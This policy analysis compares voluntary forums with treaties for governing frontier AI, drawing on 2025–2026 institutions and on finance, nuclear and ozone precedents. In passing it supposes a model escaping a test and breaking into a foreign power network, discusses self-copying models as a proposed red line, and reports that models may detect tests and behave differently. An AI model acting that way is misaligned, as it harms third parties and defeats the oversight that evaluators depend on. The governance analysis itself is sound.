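The organisation's planned work is mostly technical. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states. RCC says the organisation also aims to widen access to AI and promote safe, ethical systems.

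Standards could matter more than the general aims. If 37 countries bought only AI systems that met a common standard, developers would have a strong commercial reason to follow it, even if it wasn't legally binding. But compatibility standards don't ensure that systems are safe, so the organisation would have to choose to write safety standards as well.

Whether it can do so depends on its leadership and governance. These were still unsettled after the signing, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. A unanimity rule would let any member block a demanding standard, while giving the host country extra influence would make it hard for the United States ever to join. Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of a Chinese attempt to build an alternative structure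 for AI governance.

### Pax Silica

The United States has built its own group of partners through Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths that the State Department launched in December 2025. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a second summit, in Washington, in June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

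Pax Silica involves funding as well as statements. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for American funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a pilot to track and speed up shipments through Panama's ports. A system that records where advanced chips go could later help verify a treaty on AI training, though the project doesn't concern model safety. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation.

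### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a single resolution. Governments and other participants discuss policy in the dialogue, and the panel supplies the evidence, but neither can make binding rules.

The Geneva session in July 2026 covered four subjects: AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Governments did not have to adopt any of these proposals.

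The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the same session. The panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. It also warned that it may be too late to act once evidence of a danger is clear.

The co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This is a sensible way to keep governments with opposing policies in the same process, but it leaves nobody in the UN structure with the task of turning findings into proposed rules. A planned brief on how well different governance instruments work may come closest to doing so.

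The dialogue's next session takes place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, although the panel's mandate lasts three years. Unless the General Assembly extends it, the dialogue could end while the panel is still publishing reports for it.

### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September 2026 Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety. In a framework convention, states first accept general duties and set up regular meetings, and later negotiate detailed limits in agreements usually called protocols. This lets states start before they agree on the hardest questions.

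The ozone treaties are the best precedent for an AI convention. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those limits in 1987. An AI convention might likewise begin by requiring states to report serious incidents and share safety research. A protocol on testing could follow once governments had agreed on methods.

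The main objection is that governments may take the easy first step and stop. Climate policy offers some support for this worry. States agreed a framework convention in 1992, but the first binding emissions cuts came into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified the treaty requiring them. A 13-year delay would be far too long for frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly.

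One argument for a framework is that it gives states a permanent place to negotiate, which the AI summits lack. Singapore could plausibly convene the negotiations because it belongs to the network of government testing institutes and has brought Chinese organisations into its red-teaming challenges.

Negotiating through the UN would still be slow. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and adopted the text five years later. It then needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. A smaller group of willing states could move faster, but a safety convention without the United States and China would miss most of the developers it was meant to cover.

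### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the month President Xi Jinping visited the United States, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The agreement is political, so neither government has a legal duty to warn the other.

If an American company's model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. A quick message explaining what had happened and offering technical help could prevent retaliation. The same would apply if a Chinese company's model broke into an American network.

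A communication channel works only if both sides use it, and the United States and China have a poor record of doing so. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A government may also hesitate to report an AI incident because the report would reveal what its companies' models can do.

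The US federal government may also lack information about serious AI incidents to share with other governments, because the duties to report them come from state law. A developer could tell California officials about a breach within the legal deadline and still leave the federal government uninformed for days.

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It legally requires parties to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and China could agree to a similar duty to report AI incidents, but would first have to define which incidents count. The two countries' leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami, due in mid-December 2026.

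### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would restrict developers much more directly. The proposals differ mainly in what would trigger a restriction: the amount of computing power used, a particular dangerous behaviour, or an attempt to build AI far more capable than people.

#### A compute threshold with audits

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier treaty proposals and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty. States would set a threshold for the computing power used to develop a model. Auditors would examine models above that threshold, as well as the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

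Computing power is attractive as a trigger because outsiders can estimate it before a model exists. The total is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of training. With 100,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, typical of the hardware developers used in 2024, a developer would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 29 days. With 10,000, it would take about 290 days. Either project needs so much electricity and equipment that it is difficult to hide.

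The main objection to the threshold is that computing power is a poor measure of danger, and gets worse over time. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and would fall below the threshold despite being just as dangerous. A developer can also add abilities after the main training run, or give a model more time to work on each problem.

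Supporters reply that the threshold only decides who gets an audit, so it doesn't need to measure danger exactly, and that states can lower it as methods improve. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission adjust its threshold. This is a good answer for a few years, but each reduction brings in more developers, many of them harmless, and adds to the auditors' workload.

Giving the institutes power to order a pause would be the harder change. The existing network has no such power, and China doesn't belong to it. The institutes would also need to agree on testing methods, because a developer ordered to stop would challenge conflicting scores like those from their first joint test.

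#### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on which AI uses and behaviors to prohibit. More than 200 prominent people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed it at the launch. Its suggested prohibitions include AI control of nuclear weapons, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

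A treaty of this kind would name the forbidden conduct, and each state would ban it at home and punish violations. This has a political advantage over a compute threshold, because governments that disagree about regulating AI in general may still agree to ban a short list of seriously harmful acts. The signatories asked for an agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away, and none of the agreements between states described here meets the request.

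Critics object that red lines are easier to state than to test. If states banned models that can copy themselves without approval, testers would have to decide whether a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts has crossed the line, and whether a success counts if they first removed the model's safeguards. They would also find out only after the developer had built the model.

Supporters of red lines on AI usually reply that a clear prohibition is useful even when weakly enforced, because it settles what counts as wrongdoing. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention gives evidence for both sides. It made biological weapons illegitimate almost everywhere, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Red lines on AI would probably restrain open conduct, such as selling a model for a forbidden use, much better than secret work in a government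 laboratory.

Red lines would also be easier to test if states defined them as measurable warning levels below the forbidden behaviour. A developer whose model copied itself in one test out of 50 might then have to stop training and call in outside evaluators. The Seoul ministers' plan for common risk thresholds would have been a first step toward such levels.

#### A ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it. The statement is a few lines long and leaves the design of the ban to governments.

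The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft agreement a month later. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, so the ban would cover training the kinds of models that companies already sell. States would track advanced chips and check how owners use them. They would also ban research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing power. People could keep using existing models.

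The strongest objection is that countries could cheat. A country that secretly continued could gain a decisive advantage over those that stopped, so each government has a reason to suspect the others and to keep going itself. The research ban would be especially hard to check, since a few people with a good idea need far less space and power than a data centre. A ban would also delay benefits that more capable models might bring, such as new medicines.

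The draft is designed for states that distrust each other, so it relies on verification. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record new chips at the factory and inspect the places that hold them. The institute also argues that a state has no reason to want to win the race if it believes superintelligence would kill everyone. This argument depends on governments sharing the institute's view of the danger. A government that thinks the risk is small, or that it could control superintelligence, would see a ban mainly as a loss.

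The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that better training methods could make its limits ineffective. Governments would also have to find the chips already in use, after years of sales without a register. Some of the preparation would still be useful under a weaker treaty. For example, a register of advanced chips would help auditors enforce a compute threshold even if governments never agreed to stop.

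## When does a voluntary forum do better than a treaty, and when worse?

A voluntary forum tends to do better than a treaty when a few governments need to act quickly and each has its own reasons to comply, and worse when members have to penalise outsiders, inspect one another or keep a promise after a change of government. A treaty needs specific provisions to do these things, and existing AI treaties have few of them. Some non-binding bodies in other fields, especially the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, put more pressure on governments than many treaties do.

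### Why governments choose informal agreements

Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gave four reasons why governments avoid treaties. They may want to avoid making a formal and visible national pledge, avoid a difficult ratification, agree quickly and quietly, or stay free to change or abandon the agreement later. Informal agreements can still deal with important subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis.

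The same flexibility makes informal agreements fragile. In the last years of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, European central banks had a tacit agreement not to exchange most of their dollars for gold. Lipson explains that Germany and France abandoned it because they believed the United States had broken its own tacit promise to control inflation, and the system collapsed. AI developers' promises to pause only if their competitors do are similarly fragile.

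Domestic politics and power also affect whether governments choose a voluntary forum or a treaty. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) argues that governments may choose an informal organisation because they couldn't get a formal one approved at home, or because their negotiators want to keep their independence. When states disagree about how formal an organisation should be, power helps decide the outcome. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president who wants results on AI within one term has a strong reason to avoid a treaty.

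Commitments made in a voluntary forum are less credible than those in a treaty. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law or leave out monitoring, because both choices make international promises, which are already hard to enforce, less believable.

### Depth against breadth

A promise can also be easy to keep because it requires very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They compare measuring compliance to counting a school orchestra's wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces.

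Deeper agreements need stronger punishments because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The summits fit this pattern. Governments kept their promises to meet and publish reports, which required little of them, but dropped the plan for common risk thresholds. A treaty requiring those meetings and reports would have had an excellent compliance record but changed almost nothing.

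Environmental treaties show that a deeper agreement needn't have fewer members, though governments often assume it must, and the New Delhi declaration's vague text and long list of supporters might suggest the same. Specific obligations do seem to put countries off, but monitoring and enforcement provisions don't, and practical help for members attracts more countries. An AI agreement could therefore offer developing countries computing power or help with testing instead of weakening its text.

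### A worked example with ten states

The economist Scott Barrett has studied how many states can cooperate when nobody can force them to. Barrett (1994) concluded that environmental agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource. The example here uses a simpler model from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

Suppose ten equal states can each restrain their AI developers, for instance by holding back dangerous models until they are safe. Each state that does so loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would lose 7 on balance. If all ten acted, each would gain 20 (10 × 3 − 10).

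The smallest group that gains has four members, each of which gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one member leaves, the other three would get 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they stop too, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 2. Members therefore prefer to stay. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The group stays at four, and the six outsiders do better than the members.

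In Barrett's model, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10 ÷ 3. If the cost stays at 10, changing the benefit gives these results:

| Benefit to every state from each act | Stable group | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

All ten states cooperate only when there is little to gain from it. As the gain from cooperating rises, restraint becomes worthwhile for a smaller group, so more states can stay out without the agreement collapsing. A near-universal declaration may therefore be a sign that its supporters have little at stake.

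Barrett also considered the case where every state that signed an agreement complied with it. With costs like those in the example, the stable group was no larger. The difficulty was getting states to join, so making the agreement legally binding would not help by itself.

A state always does 7 better by staying out of a working group than by joining it, so all ten states would join if the members could impose a penalty of 8 on every outsider. The members would have to be willing to carry out the threat, and they may not be if it hurts them too.

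The model is a rough guide because it assumes that all states are identical and that costs and benefits rise linearly. If costs and benefits follow other patterns, large groups can stay together even when much is at stake.

### What changes when two countries dominate

In practice, AI development is very unequal. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Institutions in the two countries also produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

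This concentration seems ideal for a small forum because two governments could cover nearly all frontier development, but it also changes how the cost is split. Suppose the totals in the ten-state example stay the same, but each state's cost of restraint, and the benefit its restraint gives every state, are proportional to its share of computing power. If only the top two restrain their developers, every state gets 27, which is 90% of the full benefit. The second state bears a cost of 15 and so gains 12 overall, while the largest bears a cost of 75 and loses 48.

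The largest state would therefore refuse, although the other nine would gain 228 between them and could more than compensate it, perhaps with trade concessions. These invented numbers may exaggerate the problem, because the largest state would lose less from restraint that applied only to the most dangerous models, and it might fear an accident at home more than other states do. Even so, keeping the group small isn't enough to secure agreement if its most important member has the most to lose.

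The UN panel found that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Each firm faces much the same choice as a state in the example, because a firm that delays bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit. A government can solve this problem among its own developers by requiring them all to delay together, so they act as one player in international talks.

Companies would find this harder to arrange themselves. Barrett points out that firms can make a lawful agreement enforceable in court through a contract, but may be unable to negotiate openly if cooperation is illegal. Competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A government could grant a narrow exemption for safety agreements, but without one, each developer has to make its promise alone and hope the others follow.

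AI has an advantage over many environmental problems because governments can deny advanced chips to countries that stay outside an agreement, whereas they can't exclude a country from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that computing power is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it. At several steps in that chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market, according to the UN panel. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC manufactures leading-edge chips, and Nvidia designs AI chips. The governments with authority over these companies could put outsiders at a real disadvantage.

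### Precedents in finance, nuclear exports and ozone

#### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The standards, which now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction, aren't legally binding. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well those laws work. FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and agrees an action plan with each.

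Banks and investors impose much of the penalty for being on a FATF list. After FATF updated its lists on 30 October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider the lists when reviewing their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Banks may then ask more questions about payments from a listed country or stop doing business there.

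*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found a large fall, averaging 7.6% of GDP according to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*. Both studies found a cost, but its size is uncertain.

Governments have a strong reason to get off the grey list. FATF added Monaco in June 2024, and Monaco had substantially completed its action plan by October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it later that month, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

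The method works less well on countries with very little or very great financial power. Iran and North Korea remain on a stricter list, and both were already largely cut off from Western banks. FATF has criticised the United States but never grey-listed it. Passing the required laws also doesn't prove that a country has reduced money laundering.

#### The Basel Committee

Central bankers from ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after a series of bank failures. Its standards have no legal force until governments put them into national law. The first major standard, in 1988, set international banks' minimum capital at 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries adopted it.

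The Basel Committee's later mistakes are a warning for AI. In 2004 it let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. After the 2008 financial crisis, it concluded that some of these calculations varied too much and made banks look safer than they were. In 2017 it agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. The Seoul commitments let AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds without any comparable minimum.

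Peer review in banking has had mixed results. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades and a public embarrassment for such a large market. Several members, including the United States and the EU, also missed the January 2023 start date for the last part of the post-crisis standards, and the committee could only report the delays.

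#### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, a small group of exporting countries agreed on guidelines for what they would sell and to whom. This group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its guidelines aren't binding, so each government applies them through its own export licences.

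The Nuclear Suppliers Group could start small because few countries could supply reactors and fuel technology. It also tightened its rules without a treaty. Since 1992, its guidelines have required most buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities before receiving major items.

But members made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from the inspection condition. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group allowed this. Other members disputed the claim but imposed no penalty. An AI chip group would face the same pressure to excuse an ally or an important customer.

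#### The ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added strict rules to the Vienna Convention in stages. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. The protocol lets parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications, which avoids one of the main disadvantages of treaties.

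Two provisions made joining attractive. Parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

Barrett warned against treating this as a general model. The benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The remaining problem was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to them. Frontier AI is a harder case, since the leading countries expect large economic and military benefits from continuing to develop it.

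Scientists could also check compliance with the protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI lacks this means of verification, because although a large training run uses a lot of electricity, measuring the air wouldn't show what the model can do.

### Forums and treaties compared

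The AI record so far gives this comparison:

| | Voluntary forums | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The White House accord took about a week from first conversation to signing | The Council of Europe convention opened in September 2024 and is still not in force; the Shanghai organisation took a year from proposal to signing |
| Precision | The Seoul commitments set a deadline for frameworks but let companies choose their thresholds | The Council of Europe convention lets each state choose how to cover private companies |
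| Participation | 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China | The United States has signed only the European convention and China only the Shanghai agreement |
| Verification | The American institute completed more than 40 evaluations, with developers' consent | The European convention requires reports from states but provides no inspectors |
| Durability | The Seoul plan for common thresholds disappeared within nine months | States that join the European convention stay bound for at least three months after giving notice |
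| Response to breach | Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had no framework in September 2026 and faced no penalty | The European convention's members can discuss a problem and make recommendations, but can't impose a fine |

Existing treaties are clearly better than forums only in durability, and even that is untested because no AI treaty with safety duties is in force. Forums involve more of the most important states and do more practical testing. Neither has a serious way to enforce promises. It would therefore be unfair to compare today's forums with an ideal treaty that has inspectors and penalties, unless the leading states showed some willingness to sign one.

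Treaties can be quick, as the Shanghai organisation's was, though its light duties probably helped. The European convention places heavier duties on its members and has taken much longer.

A treaty can also influence behaviour before it enters into force. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, but the Reagan administration said it "would not undercut" the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The United States abandoned the limits in 1986 after accusing the Soviet Union of violations. A signed but unratified AI treaty might work the same way, though it would depend on mutual trust as much as an informal agreement would.

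Precise rules are difficult to set in both treaties and voluntary forums because the technology keeps changing. Scholefield and colleagues found that the main thresholds for training computation in proposed international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have states review the number at least once a year, while other researchers want reviews as often as every couple of months. Few treaties could change that quickly unless their members let a technical body adjust the number. The Montreal Protocol has a similar arrangement, which lets a meeting of its parties tighten existing limits.

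Forums can be durable when their work needs no new political agreement. The scientific reports begun at Bletchley continue, and 29 countries nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN dialogue, by contrast, has a formal mandate but only one more session.

The Carnegie Endowment warns that when institutions overlap, a country that dislikes the rules in one can shift its efforts to another or help create a rival. Voluntary forums are especially vulnerable to this because members can leave without breaking any legal duty. A treaty reduces the risk, but only among the states that join it.

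### Could AI forums add peer review and penalties?

FATF shows that a forum can have both without becoming a treaty. An AI version might work as follows:

1. Governments agree a short list of practices that outsiders can check. For example, each country's frontier developers would have published frameworks, and an outside body would test major models before release.
2. Officials and testers from other members examine how well a country meets the list, with access to its testing institute and, by consent, its developers.
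3. The forum publishes a grade and gives the country a deadline for fixing any serious weakness.
4. If the country misses the deadline, the forum puts it on a public list that buyers, insurers and investors can use.

The ten-member network of government institutes has the staff best suited to the second step, and its guide for evaluators offers a common method. The OECD could also help, because it already runs peer reviews of its members' foreign aid.

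The reviewers would have to avoid claiming too much. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own statement that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Nobody can anticipate every dangerous use, and the UN panel adds that models may detect a test and behave differently. Reviewers could still check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and what its managers did about bad results. Bank supervisors similarly check a bank's procedures without guaranteeing that it will never fail.

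Peer reviewers would also need access. The UN panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". FATF's reviewers can examine banking rules that governments already enforce, but most governments have no comparable AI rules. Domestic laws such as California's and the EU's would make international peer review easier, because reviewers could ask officials how they enforce those laws.

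#### Who would impose the penalty?

The fourth step is the hardest to copy. Banks react to the grey list partly because their own regulators expect them to assess risk, and a bank that ignores the list may get into trouble with them. A company that buys an AI model usually has no such duty. It may even prefer a developer that spends less time on safety, if the model is cheaper or available sooner.

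Governments could create that pressure without a treaty by coordinating their procurement conditions. A developer can turn down one government's contract, but if 20 countries agreed on the same conditions, it would lose 20 customers by refusing. The countries would have to apply the conditions equally to domestic and foreign suppliers, or they would look protectionist. Insurers could also charge more to cover a developer that failed a review, especially if courts held developers liable for harm their models caused.

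Listing companies would probably work better than listing countries. The countries with the most frontier developers have large home markets and plenty of capital, so they have less to lose from a grey list than Monaco did. A listed company could lose business to a rival in the same country. The forum could begin with the eight Seoul signatories that have no framework, since they have already accepted the standard.

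Withholding chips would be a much stronger penalty. Governments with authority over chip design, manufacturing and equipment could follow the model of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree to license exports only to buyers that meet minimum safety conditions. Many of these governments already work together. The Netherlands, home of ASML, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, and Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan, home of TSMC, endorsed its principles separately. Pax Silica would have to add safety to its work on supply chains.

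China would have good reason to see such a rule as another attempt to hold back its industry, particularly if American developers could buy the same chips without meeting the conditions. The rule would be more credible if it applied to American data centres too, but the US government would have to consent, and it has the most to lose. A forum can penalise smaller countries and individual companies without a treaty, but it can't make the United States and China restrain themselves. Neither is likely to show restraint for long without a way to check on the other.
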